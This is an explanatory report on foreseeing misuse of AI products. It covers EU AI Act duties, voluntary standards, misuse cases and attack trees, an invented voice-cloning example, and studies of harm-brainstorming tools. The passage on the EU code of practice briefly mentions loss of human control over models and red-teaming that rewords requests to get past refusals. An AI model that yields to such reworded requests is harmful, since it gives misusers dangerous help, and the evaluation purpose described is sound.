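Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. For risks they can't eliminate, they must add controls where appropriate, and give the organisations that use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. A provider that only adds a warning to the manual when it could have removed the dangerous feature has probably not complied. Providers must also test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds they set in advance.

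The drafting leaves a gap because the fourth step refers back to the risks found in the first, which concern intended use only. On a narrow reading, a provider must evaluate foreseeable misuse but need not take Article 9 measures against it. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act more broadly, as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. The broader reading fits the rest of the Act better, since the rules on human oversight mention foreseeable misuse. But the recital about predictable behaviour states that providers don't have to retrain a system specifically to address misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so.

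A larger limitation is that the Article 9 duty depends on the system's purpose, not on the worst thing somebody could do with it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit as examples of high-risk systems. A voice-cloning application for patients or film studios would not normally qualify, even if it is attractive to scammers. Its provider would have to mark the output as artificial, but Article 9 would not apply.

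Under the Act, responsibility for a product like the wristband can shift from its maker to an employer. The maker, selling it to people who want regular hours, would probably not be the provider of a high-risk system. An employer who turned an AI system of this kind into a tool for assigning shifts could become the provider of such a system and take on the duties that go with it. The maker therefore has little reason to prevent this misuse, although it may well be the only party that knows how inaccurate the device is.

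### When the duties apply

None of the Article 9 duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

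Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard will be presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Teams preparing now have the text of Article 9 but no official standard for carrying it out.

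The amendment also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. White & Case advise companies whose generative systems can produce such content to review their safeguards as a priority. For image generators, this misuse now falls under the restricted list instead of being weighed as one risk among others.

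### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. It is guidance, so following it creates no legal duty. Most of it is similar to Microsoft's form. Organisations document a system's intended and unintended uses, its reasonably foreseeable misuse, the people it could affect, its benefits and harms, and its possible failures. They then document the measures they will take. They also decide when in a project to do the assessment, who approves it, and what thresholds define a sensitive or restricted use.

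Those last decisions are the standard's main contribution, because a team can easily download somebody else's questions but must still decide who reads the answers and which answers would stop a launch. The standard lets each organisation set its own thresholds, so a company that sets them very high could follow the guidance and escalate almost nothing.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities. Under "map", an organisation describes the system's purpose, setting and likely impacts, and under "measure" it tests and tracks the risks. Under "manage" it decides what to do about them, including whether to go ahead with development or deployment. Microsoft organises its own programme under the same four headings.

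The framework organizes a company's work on risk, but it has too few specific prompts about misuse to serve as a question set. Under "map", for instance, teams estimate how likely and how large each impact is, using past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of people outside the team. This advice would be useful to a voice-cloning company, which could learn from many past scams, but it is less useful for a new capability that nobody has yet misused.

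### Severe misuse of the most capable models

The EU AI Act defines misuse in relation to a system's intended purpose, but people can use a large language model for almost anything. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, and must assess and reduce Union-wide risks.

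A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Developers who sign its safety chapter must consider four risks every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with serious cyberattacks;
- manipulation of people on a large scale;
- loss of human control over the model.

The first three are mainly forms of misuse. Developers must also look for other systemic risks their model could pose. For each risk, they work out how the model could lead to harm, test what it can do, and compare the results with limits they set beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it or hold the model back. Testers should try as hard as a realistic misuser would to draw out dangerous abilities, since a model may refuse a straightforward request but comply when the request is cleverly worded. Developers report their reasoning to the AI Office,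 the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

This is much more demanding than question 3.5 on Microsoft's form, where a team can write a paragraph about misuse without testing anything. According to European Parliament Research, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, though without fines for their providers in the first year. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind developers who don't sign. The Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for these models.

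NIST's draft guidance AI 800-1, which reached its second draft in January 2025, is entirely about misuse. Under the guidance, developers begin by describing who might misuse a model, for what purpose and by what means. Before they build a model, they estimate what it will be able to do, for example from the abilities of similar models. They then plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, put safeguards in place before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. Theft is included because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

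The draft also directs developers to consider how much a model adds to what people could do without it. None of the conference or product forms states this as clearly, and considering it changes the answers a great deal. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little, but one that finds the mistakes in a novice's procedure may add a lot, even if every fact it mentions is public.

Companies have similar rules. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes extra reviews for models that could significantly help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out destructive cyberattacks, or that could do expert work on their own. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Ordinary fraud would rarely meet these criteria, so a developer that has tested whether its model can help with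 nerve agents still needs to check whether its product could be used for scams.

### Choosing a set

A team should settle its legal duties first, because they aren't optional. A company that plans to sell recruitment software in Europe in 2028 should use the four steps of Article 9 now, even though the duty doesn't start until December 2027, because the data and features it chooses in the meantime will be hard to change later. The developer of a very large general-purpose model has no such grace period and should start from the code of practice.

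After that, the severity of the worst plausible misuse should count for more than the size of the company or the product. The drug-discovery firm's software had a narrow and admirable purpose, and an afternoon of Consequence Scanning among its own chemists might easily have missed chemical weapons. For a system that could contribute to many deaths, a better guide than Consequence Scanning is to combine advice from an outside weapons expert with the questions in AI 800-1 about who might misuse the system, how they might do it, and how much the system would help them.

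For less dangerous products, the type of system should determine which questions a team uses. Microsoft's form suits a product with a definite purpose, such as the wristband, because its makers can compare the intended use with the unsupported ones. The prompts in *Harms Modeling* suit a flexible tool such as voice-cloning software, where the difficulty is thinking of the harms. A team adding only a small feature to a product it has already assessed can reasonably use Consequence Scanning with the extra question about adversaries.

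A team short of staff time can reasonably shorten the check, but it should keep the parts that lead to a decision. A team with one day could list possible uses, sort them, answer Microsoft's misuse question, check its three triggers, and write a proposed design change beside each serious harm. It would skip most of the form's other questions, but it should still name one person outside the team who will read the answers and can delay the launch.

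## How to write misuse scenarios, with a worked example

All of these question sets require the team to imagine what a misuser would do, which is the hardest part of the work. Teams usually do this by writing misuse scenarios of about a paragraph each, like the abuse cases that security engineers write.

### The procedure

A team should write its first scenarios before it chooses its data and decides how to release the system. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, put this work at the earliest stage of a project, when the team is still deciding what problem to solve and has made few technical decisions. They advise teams to write down both the intended use and the specific uses that would be harmful or inappropriate. Release plans matter as much as data because most misusers need access to the system first, and a company that has promised its customers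 a downloadable version can't easily back out of that promise.

Some misuses become apparent only when there is working software to try, as the drug-discovery scientists found, so one early session isn't enough. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, recommend looking for misuse at every major stage, from planning to retirement, and reviewing the list at least once a year. If a small team can't manage that many rounds, a sensible minimum is one session before it collects data and another when it has a working prototype.

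The builders have to take part because they know what the system can do. They may know little about what an abuser wants, so the team also needs someone with first-hand knowledge of the abuse, such as a fraud investigator or an adviser from a domestic violence charity, and someone from the group most likely to be hurt. Barrett and colleagues would include product developers, user-experience designers, and policy and ethics staff, with security specialists added for misuse. They mention people from outside the organisation only as an option, which seems the wrong priority for a product whose victims would mostly be outsiders. A security engineer knows how people break into computers, but that is little help in predicting what a jealous former husband will do with a product that works as designed. Software can also suggest scenarios, but the team still has to judge them.

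The team then lists what the system can do, separately from what it is for. Microsoft similarly distinguishes a system's features from its intended uses. Describing a system by its purpose, such as "helps patients speak", focuses the team on patients. The list would instead say that the system "speaks any typed sentence in a recorded person's voice", which leaves open who made the recording, who is typing and who is listening, and many misuses come from changing one of those three people.

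For each capability, the team writes down:

1. the actor;
2. what the actor wants;
3. the access the actor needs, both to the system and to anything else, such as recordings;
4. the steps, in plain words;
5. the victim, who may never have used the system;
6. what the actor could already do without the system.

Naming the actor precisely helps. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, suggest that a company worried about sabotage by competitors should call the actor "competitor", because the name makes the motive clear. "Hacker" and "bad actor" give no motive, so the team can't work out what such a person would do next.

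The sixth item is easy to skip, although NIST's draft guidance on misuse also emphasises it. The team should finish listing the scenarios before scoring them or choosing mitigations. Sindre and Opdahl distinguish the requirement that a misuse should not happen, which the team can record at once, from the design decision about how to prevent it, which the team can easily make too early.

### What misuse cases and attack trees add

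A misuse case is essentially the same as an abuse case. Sindre and Opdahl recommend starting with the normal uses, because "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". The team then adds the likely misusers, and finally checks which normal functions each misuse relies on. This last step matters because many attacks need only functions that the designers included on purpose.

Their template separates two kinds of condition that must hold for a misuse to succeed. Preconditions are within the system's control, such as allowing an administrator to log in from outside the building. Assumptions are outside its control, such as the administrator actually doing so. If any condition fails, that particular misuse fails too, so the list of preconditions shows a designer where to intervene. The method can also show that a cheap, useful but unnecessary feature allows a misuse that is very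 expensive to prevent. Sindre and Opdahl suggest that it may then be wise to drop the feature.

Alexander (2003), in *Misuse Cases*, compares the analysis to chess. A driver locks the car, a thief responds by breaking in and bypassing the ignition, and the manufacturer then adds a digital code to the key. A team that stops after its first defence will overrate that defence. Alexander also applies the method where nobody is hostile, such as by treating icy weather as an agent that "intends" to make a car skid. Teams can therefore use the same template for misapplication, where the actor means no harm.

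Security engineers mostly worry about people who attack a system, so machine-learning teams need to adapt the method to include people who use the system to harm others, such as a fraudster who clones a voice. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to mark whether each misuse case describes an attack on the system or an attack that uses it. A team that finds only attacks on its own system has probably overlooked ways the system could be used to harm other people.

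An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal instead of the system's functions. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of opening a safe. A burglar could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange beforehand for a faulty installation. Each is a branch, and the burglar needs only one. Some branches divide into steps that are all necessary. To overhear the combination, for instance, the burglar must listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it.

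The team can assign a cost to each step and work upwards. If the attacker can choose between options, the team takes the cost of the cheapest, and if the attacker needs every step, it adds the costs together. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe somebody who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner gives that person a pay rise and the bribe goes up to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the burglar switches to another method, presumably hiring thugs to make threats. A team that had considered only bribery would have overestimated the benefit of the pay rise.

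Few teams will have reliable cost estimates for misusing a new product, but Schneier notes that simpler labels such as "easy" and "difficult" work the same way. He also advises giving the tree to someone else, who may think of more branches, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Kárpáti, Redda and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with practitioners at their workplaces. Attack trees tended to help people identify more threats, as in two earlier experiments with students, while misuse cases tended to draw out threats from earlier stages of development. Sindre and Opdahl, who had proposed misuse cases, co-wrote the paper, which makes the result in favour of attack trees more convincing. However, finding more threats doesn't necessarily mean finding more serious ones. A product team could reasonably start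 with misuse cases, which suit the early stages, and then draw an attack tree for the one or two worst goals.

### What lay participants add

People from an affected group may know nothing about machine learning. For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States to find out what the general public can contribute. They recruited the participants online across several ethnic and age groups. The participants read about an imaginary technology similar to the generative AI of the time, and about a more capable version five to ten years in the future. Each participant chose one application of the technology and described the harm it might do if people misused it and if it worked badly. They then described the effects of never developing that application.

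In the answers about misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological effects, such as manipulation and damage to mental health, and 33% mentioned economic effects, such as lost income. Only about 4% mentioned help for criminals, partly because the survey asked how misuse would affect people and not who would be responsible. Compared with an expert list of harms, the participants added a loss of trust in institutions but seldom mentioned environmental damage or the labour that goes into training data. This suggests that lay participants are most useful for describing who is harmed and how, and that a team should ask specialists who would misuse the system and what steps they would take.

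Participants' views on whether anybody should develop a use were most closely linked to the harm they expected if nobody did. Developers of a product for patients should therefore ask patients what they would lose if a risky feature were removed, since a list of misuses would not include that loss.

The survey is a limited guide for product teams. It was about AI in general, and its participants were English speakers in one country who use an online survey site. GPT-4 sorted about three-quarters of the written answers into categories, with moderate to substantial agreement with the researchers' own sorting. People discussing a particular product they might use themselves could well give more specific answers.

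### An invented example: a voice-cloning tool for patients

In this example, a fictional company plans an application for people who are losing their speech through illness. Patients record their voices while they still can, and the software later uses their own voice to read out whatever they type. The intended use is everyday conversation at home, at work and on the telephone.

Some patients have already lost their speech by the time they hear of the product, so the company plans to accept old home videos and voicemail messages as well as new recordings. A relative or carer may set up the account. Users can save speech as an audio file and send it as a voice message. If an employer pays for a worker's account, the employer manages it. The company hasn't yet collected its training data and can still change all these plans.

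*Not My Voice!* (2024), a survey of the harms of speech generators, reports that most researchers in the field point out possible benefits but rarely consider negative consequences. It also notes a sharp increase since March 2023 in voice-related incidents recorded in an OECD database, though such counts partly reflect how much attention a subject receives.

The company's engineers invite a fraud investigator, an adviser from a domestic violence charity and a patient to join them. The group agrees that the software can do four things. It can copy a voice from any uploaded recordings, speak any typed sentence in that voice, including during a telephone call, and save the speech as a file. It also keeps the voice available to anyone with the password while the account is open. Nothing in this list limits the software to patients. The group then writes four misuse scenarios.

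**A fraudster imitates a relative.** The actor is a stranger who wants money and has no technical skill. He needs an ordinary account and recordings of a young woman, which he finds online. He pretends to be a patient, copies her voice and calls her parents about an emergency that requires immediate payment. The parents lose their savings, and the daughter learns that a stranger has used her voice to rob them. Without the product, he could use another voice-cloning service or tell the same story without a cloned voice.

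Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a real crime like this one and quotes a marketing professor's view that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. The company's product could add to the risk even though the fraudster has alternatives, because it would accept old, poor recordings, which rival products may not, and he can't ask the daughter to sit for a recording session. But dropping that feature would exclude patients who have no voice left to record.

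**An abusive former partner impersonates a victim.** The actor wants to punish his former wife, who has lost her speech and uses the product. He set up her account when they lived together and still knows the password. He types hurtful or alarming messages, saves them as audio in her voice and sends them to her friends and her manager. She may lose friends or her job. Without the product, he could still write emails in her name, but people who know her would probably find her voice harder to doubt.

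Engineers thinking about strangers could easily miss this scenario. Checking that the speaker agreed to the copying wouldn't help, because she did agree. Checking the actor's identity when he opened the account wouldn't help either, because he was a genuine carer then. She would also have trouble denying the messages, because if she telephoned her friends they would hear the same synthetic voice. The test that Sindre and Opdahl suggest could apply to the function that saves speech as a file, which is useful but not necessary for conversation and could be expensive to protect against somebody with the right password. The patient in the group may reply that she uses voice messages to keep in touch with her grandchildren.

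**A thief passes a bank's voice check.** Some banks identify telephone customers partly by their voices. The thief wants to empty a customer's account and already has some of her personal details. He needs access to the product and recordings of her voice. He clones her voice, calls the bank, passes the check and transfers her money. The customer may spend weeks trying to recover it, and the bank may have to bear the loss. Without the product, he could use another cloning service or try to persuade a bank employee to help him.

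In an attack tree for stealing the money by telephone, getting past the voice check would be one branch and persuading the staff another. On the first branch the thief needs both the customer's details and her voice, so the bank can block it by asking for something he is unlikely to have. The professor in Arshad's article recommends that families agree on a safe word. That could protect the parents in the first scenario, but it would not help this customer, because her family is not on the call.

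The patient would notice another problem, because she also calls her bank in a synthetic voice. If banks responded to fraud by rejecting all synthetic speech, they would lock out the people the product is for. Alexander warns that security can become so strict that legitimate users go elsewhere, but these patients might have no alternative.

**An employer keeps using a departed worker's voice.** The actor is an office manager whose company paid for a worker's account and, with her agreement, used her voice for its telephone greetings. After she leaves, nobody closes the account, and the manager keeps typing new announcements because callers like the voice and the company has paid for the year. The former worker hears herself advertising a business she no longer works for and is not paid. Without the product, the manager could replay old greetings but would have to hire someone to record new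 ones.

This is misapplication, since the manager is acting in good faith and may believe the company owns the voice. He seems the least dangerous of the four actors, but he may gain the most from the product, because he probably wouldn't look for a cloning service if the account had closed. He is also the easiest to stop, because he isn't hiding and would probably obey a clear rule that a voice belongs to the speaker. A team that considered only criminals would have no reason to write that rule.

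### A vague answer and a usable one

Asked about misuse on a form, the company could write that its product "could be used for fraud". This is true, but it is also true of the telephone, and it would remain true whatever the company changed. A usable answer would be:

> Anyone with an account can upload recordings of another person, and we do not check that the speaker has agreed. A stranger could copy a woman's voice from videos online and call her parents to ask for money.

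The company controls two of the preconditions in this scenario: users can upload other people's recordings, and no one checks for consent. The scenario also depends on the parents not calling their daughter before they pay, which the company doesn't control. After changing the design, the team can go through the steps again to see whether the stranger would still succeed. If no change to the product could make a scenario fail, the team has either described it too vaguely or found a misuse that it can prevent only by not releasing the product.

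The scenario needs only enough detail for the company to identify the step it might block. It can leave out the name of a particular bank and the words a fraudster would say to frighten a parent.

### Whether written scenarios help attackers

Some developers may reasonably hesitate to write down misuse scenarios, in case doing so gives ideas to people who might carry them out. Sindre and Opdahl give the example of an attack that seems unlikely until somebody publishes thorough instructions for it, which raises the risk considerably.

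The worry is weaker for misuses that are already common. Fraudsters can read about fake emergencies in the news without seeing a company's design notes. Avoiding written scenarios also has a drawback. Alexander points out that misuse cases record why a design is the way it is, and that a team that discards them risks repeating the same arguments at the next upgrade. For example, a new engineer who doesn't know about the former husband might remove an inconvenient password rule.

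For less familiar misuses, the company can restrict the detail to those who need it. Schneier observes that someone who uses a component in a larger system needs only the result at the top of its attack tree, such as how much the cheapest attack would cost. He adds that this would suit a national security agency that wants to limit who holds expertise in attacks. A product team can do the same by keeping the steps of the misuse in a document for the designers and the reviewer who can delay the launch. Everyone else, including readers of a conference checklist, would see only the actor, the harm and what the team did about it.

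But readers who can't see the steps can't judge whether the remedy works, so at least one person outside the team should see the full version. Restricting the detail also fails when the idea itself is dangerous. The drug-discovery company's alarming finding was that ordinary software could propose nerve agents, and a summary without the steps would still have revealed it. A team with a finding like that should show it to a specialist in the field before mentioning it in a paper or on a public form.

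## What developers overlook and which aids help

Developers who publish a model seldom warn that somebody could misuse it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe with those that researchers describe and with harms reported in the press. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks that developers named, 17% of those that researchers named, and more than 22% of the reported harms.

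### Where the figures come from

The risks that developers reported came from model cards, the documents published with a model that describe its uses, limits and risks. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and searched them for sections on topics such as risks, limitations and misuse. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, but 52,983 of these still contained only the standard template, which asks the developer to fill in the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had substantive content on these topics. The language model GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from those cards and sorted them into seven categories, one of which covers malicious actors and misuse.

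Rao and colleagues took the researchers' view from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. They took actual harms from the AI Incident Database, in which volunteer editors group press reports about the same event. The database held 869 incidents in January 2025.

Developers wrote mostly about biased or toxic output (44% of their mentions) and technical failures and limitations (37%). Together, these problems account for about half of the incidents. But fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for another 15%, about twice the share of disinformation, surveillance and other large-scale influence. This makes it more serious that Kaffee and colleagues' checklist has no question about fraud.

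The developers who did mention misuse were often vague. One card for a text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as the risk. Those faces could lead to a fake kidnapping call, a false advertisement or no harm, and the developer can't tell from that description what to change.

The 22% figure is misuse's share of the harms that journalists reported, which may differ a lot from its share of all harms. A politician's faked speech is more newsworthy than a slow decline in the quality of office work. The database also counts incidents rather than victims, so a scam that ruins one family could count as much as a faulty system that affects thousands.

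A few widely copied model cards may have a large influence on the 4% figure, because Rao and colleagues counted repeated mentions and many developers who adapt a popular model copy its card. Also, the people who share small translation models on Hugging Face are not usually the people whose software appears in reports of deepfake scams, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the systems rather than a failure to think about misuse.

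Errors in GPT-4o's sorting are a smaller worry. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. When Rao and colleagues tested it on the MIT repository, it wrongly chose the misuse category more often than any other. But GPT-4o sorted both the developers' risks and the incidents, so this tendency would probably raise the share labeled misuse in both groups and is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between them.

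### Whether developers could have foreseen it

Rao and colleagues suggest that misuse gets too little attention because it depends on human behaviour, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers. Hecht and colleagues, by contrast, thought many bad uses were easy to guess.

The figures mostly support Hecht and colleagues. Misuse made up almost as large a share of what researchers named as it did of the incidents, so they were able to see it as a risk. The most common misuses are also old crimes carried out with new tools. Developers don't need special insight into human nature to predict that a swindler might imitate the voice of a victim's grandson.

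Students can also foresee misuse. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, gave students a description of an imaginary video chatbot that could take on any character the user wanted. Before seeing any list of harms, students wrote that people could use it to make deepfakes, and one mentioned "stealing someone's identity". Others, who considered a version that interviewed job applicants, worried that applicants would cheat by including the right keywords.

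However, these findings don't show that people can foresee a misuse that has no precedent. Researchers may have learned of many misuses from the same news reports that fill the incident database, and the students had presumably heard of deepfakes. The comparison also uses broad categories, so it can't show that anyone predicted a particular misuse before it happened. A misuse like the drug-discovery scientists' nerve agents remains hard to foresee.

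Much of what developers overlook is probably misuse that other people already know about, and habit seems to explain this better than lack of foresight. While designing the tool described in *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who build applications by writing prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing a prompt, but none of the other six did. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a well-timed reminder could help.

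### An experiment with three aids

Farsight adds such a reminder to the software where people write prompts. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports about AI incidents and displays a warning symbol that becomes more noticeable as more of the reports resemble the prompt. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the most relevant articles, along with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. The sidebar sorts the uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses.

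The full version also has a tree diagram. The user starts from a summary of the application and expands it into uses, then the people affected by each use, then harms to those people. The language model suggests entries at each step, and the user can edit, delete or add to them.

The warning symbol measures risk by resemblance to past incidents, so a prompt that enabled a new kind of misuse might well leave it in its neutral state.

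Wang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 42 other Google employees, about half of them software engineers. Each person worked through three tasks:

1. For up to ten minutes, they listed harms that a tool for summarising emails could cause, without any aid.
2. For up to 25 minutes, they listed harms from a program that detects toxic text, using one of three aids.
3. For up to ten minutes, they listed harms from a tool for summarising articles, again without any aid.

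Fourteen people used each aid in the second task. The static guide was a document that combined Microsoft's *Harms Modeling* with a published list of 20 types of harm. The main result is the change from the first task to the third, which indicates what people could do on their own after using the aid.

| Aid in the second task | What it contained | Average change in harms listed unaided |
|---|---|---|
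| Farsight | Warning symbol, sidebar and tree | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | Warning symbol and sidebar | +3.00 |
| Static guide | *Harms Modeling* and the list of harm types | −0.14 |

The increases after both versions of the software were large and statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues tested each change against zero and did not test the aids against one another. Farsight Lite also had the larger average increase, which contradicts their later statement that the full version was more effective "across all measures". Participants rated the tree highly, but these figures give no reason to think that it taught people more than the sidebar did.

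Practice might explain some of the improvement, because the first and third tasks were so similar. The people who used the guide had the same practice and didn't improve, which counts against this explanation. But three of them listed fewer harms the second time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that working through the guide tired them. The experiment had no group that worked without any aid, which would have helped settle the question.

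Twenty-eight of the participants did a fourth task, on an application that answers mathematics questions, so that each of them used both the guide and one version of the software. They produced about four more harms with the software than with the guide. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the software generated many of the harms and participants only had to select those they agreed with and would report to colleagues.

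A longer list of harms is not necessarily a better one. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms from all the tasks. Three people rated each harm without knowing which aid the participant had used. Their ratings barely agreed, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored that harm's likelihood 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale.

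The average ratings did not change significantly after any of the aids, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the harms stayed the same. But the raters disagreed so much that a real change in either direction could easily have gone undetected. Their disagreement also matters for the severity and probability ratings in *Harms Modeling*. If experienced people differ this much, one engineer's rating of "low" should not be enough to dismiss a misuse.

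The harm counts covered every kind of harm, but Wang and colleagues also analysed recordings of participants thinking aloud. At first, most participants started with technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started with who would use the tool and for what. Both versions of Farsight led people to consider scammers, hackers and other malicious users more than the guide did. Farsight's separate heading for misuse may have helped, since two participants said they had adopted Farsight's three kinds of use as their own method.

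Some of the misuses the software suggested were implausible. For example, it sometimes suggested that scammers would use the mathematics application to explain complex investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this interesting, and others thought it was unrealistic. A team can delete a silly suggestion in seconds, but people who see many of them could learn to ignore the warnings.

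The experiment measured the harms people listed and didn't require anyone to change a design. Some participants thought of changes unprompted, such as letting people appeal when the toxicity detector wrongly removed their posts. Others felt helpless. One was glad to know about the possible misuses but added, "I feel like I can't do much about it." Another worried that people have a limited "empathy quota", which warnings without remedies could use up. Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources, but Farsight doesn't propose a mitigation for each harm.

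All the participants worked for one company, and the third task came right after the second, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasted until the next project. The language model in the examples was PaLM 2, which is now very old. A current model would probably suggest better examples of misuse, but that alone wouldn't make anyone act on them.

### Suggestions from past incidents

Farsight drew on both a language model's suggestions and reports of past incidents. Other tools focus on one or the other. AHA! (2023) generates examples of how a system's failures could harm different groups of people. BLIP (2024) collects and summarises online articles about the undesirable consequences of digital technologies, so that researchers can look beyond those they already know.

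Relevant past incidents are hard to find. Some participants in the Farsight experiment complained that its articles were too general, and they rated the articles lower than its other features. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tried to solve this problem in *RiskLens* by building software that ranks incidents by their relevance to a product. They collected 2,034 incidents from a public database and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new technology products.

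The original version compares a product and an incident on eight features, including the type of technology, the field of application, the intended users and the scale of operation. Each match adds a fixed amount to the score, with technology type adding the most, followed by field of application. Similarity between the two written descriptions also raises the score. The software converts the total into a number between 0 and 1 and shows the user the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model then writes a scenario in which something similar happens to the user's product, and suggests mitigations.

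One of their examples is Selzy, an email marketing tool. For Selzy, the software recommended a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler method, which only compared the descriptions, recommended a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. The phishing case would clearly be more useful to Selzy's developers, and it would alert them to misuse even if they had been thinking only about faults.

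Tang and colleagues report that the software gave the better recommendation in 86.2% of 246 comparisons with the simpler method, and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons on newer products. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, but it had also produced the relevance scores from which the software learned its weights, so the software had been trained to match its judge's preferences. As a check, one author judged 50 of the comparisons and a second author verified those judgements, which agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the check was not fully independent because the authors were evaluating their own system.

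In a user study of RiskLens, 21 people, mostly students and researchers familiar with AI, each drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, feasibility and confidence. There was no control group, and nobody else rated the plans. The higher ratings may reflect the time participants spent on their plans, up to two hours, rather than the effect of the tool.

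The participants' comments about relevance are more useful. One said that a privacy incident might not apply to a company that had already obtained its users' informed consent. Others wanted to know which safeguards a product already had, who was vulnerable and which country's laws applied. Tang and colleagues added 13 such features, and GPT-4o then rated the new version better than the simpler method in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. They had also changed the judging criteria, so the rise doesn't show how much the new features helped.

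A small team can use the same idea without the software by asking what made each past misuse of a similar product possible, and whether the same is true of its own design. The voice-cloning company might find that a rival's product was misused because it accepted recordings from anyone, and that its own product would too.

### Cards and grids for earlier stages

Farsight needs a prompt and RiskLens needs a product description, but a designer may want help before either exists. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 cards, each linking a value such as autonomy to questions about possible harm. Designers place the cards beside their sketches and can arrange two conflicting values on a chart to see which one a concept favours. The cards cover values and harms in general, not misuse specifically.

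Twelve professional designers used the card set for about 45 minutes to invent an AI product for students or city residents. One had sketched a feature that automatically suggested breaks when it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card beside another card, the designer realised that the feature took the choice away from the student, then restructured the whole concept.

Designers who saw the harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 changes to the core of their concept, compared with 1.84 for those who saw them later. Counting these changes comes closer to measuring an effect on the design than counting listed harms does, and the result fits the common advice to ask early. But designers chose the order in which they used the materials, and those who saw the cards early also had more time left to make changes. With only 12 people and no control group, the difference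 is only weak evidence that asking early leads to more changes.

An earlier version of the cards had sliders for scoring a concept on each value. In a survey of 30 designers, 21 objected to the sliders, and one wondered what separated a 5 from a 6 on trust. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues removed them and left designers to discuss the values instead. This seems sensible given how little the Farsight raters agreed, although a team still needs some way to decide which harm to deal with first.

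ECHO (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) is a more formal method for the same early stage. The researchers wrote short stories in which an AI system for diagnosis or hiring has one of five kinds of bias. They asked 251 students and ChatGPT to choose from a fixed list up to two likely harms to a particular person or organisation. The result is a grid with those affected down the side, the biases along the top and the harms chosen most often in the cells.

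Most of the grid concerns systems that work badly, but one column covers a problem close to misapplication. This is deployment bias, the paper's term for using a system in a setting it wasn't designed for, such as by letting it make decisions when it was meant only to assist. In the hiring stories about this bias, 56% of the people who considered the developer chose a loss of agency or control. In the medical stories, 47% of those who considered the patient chose harm to health, and 42% chose alienation.

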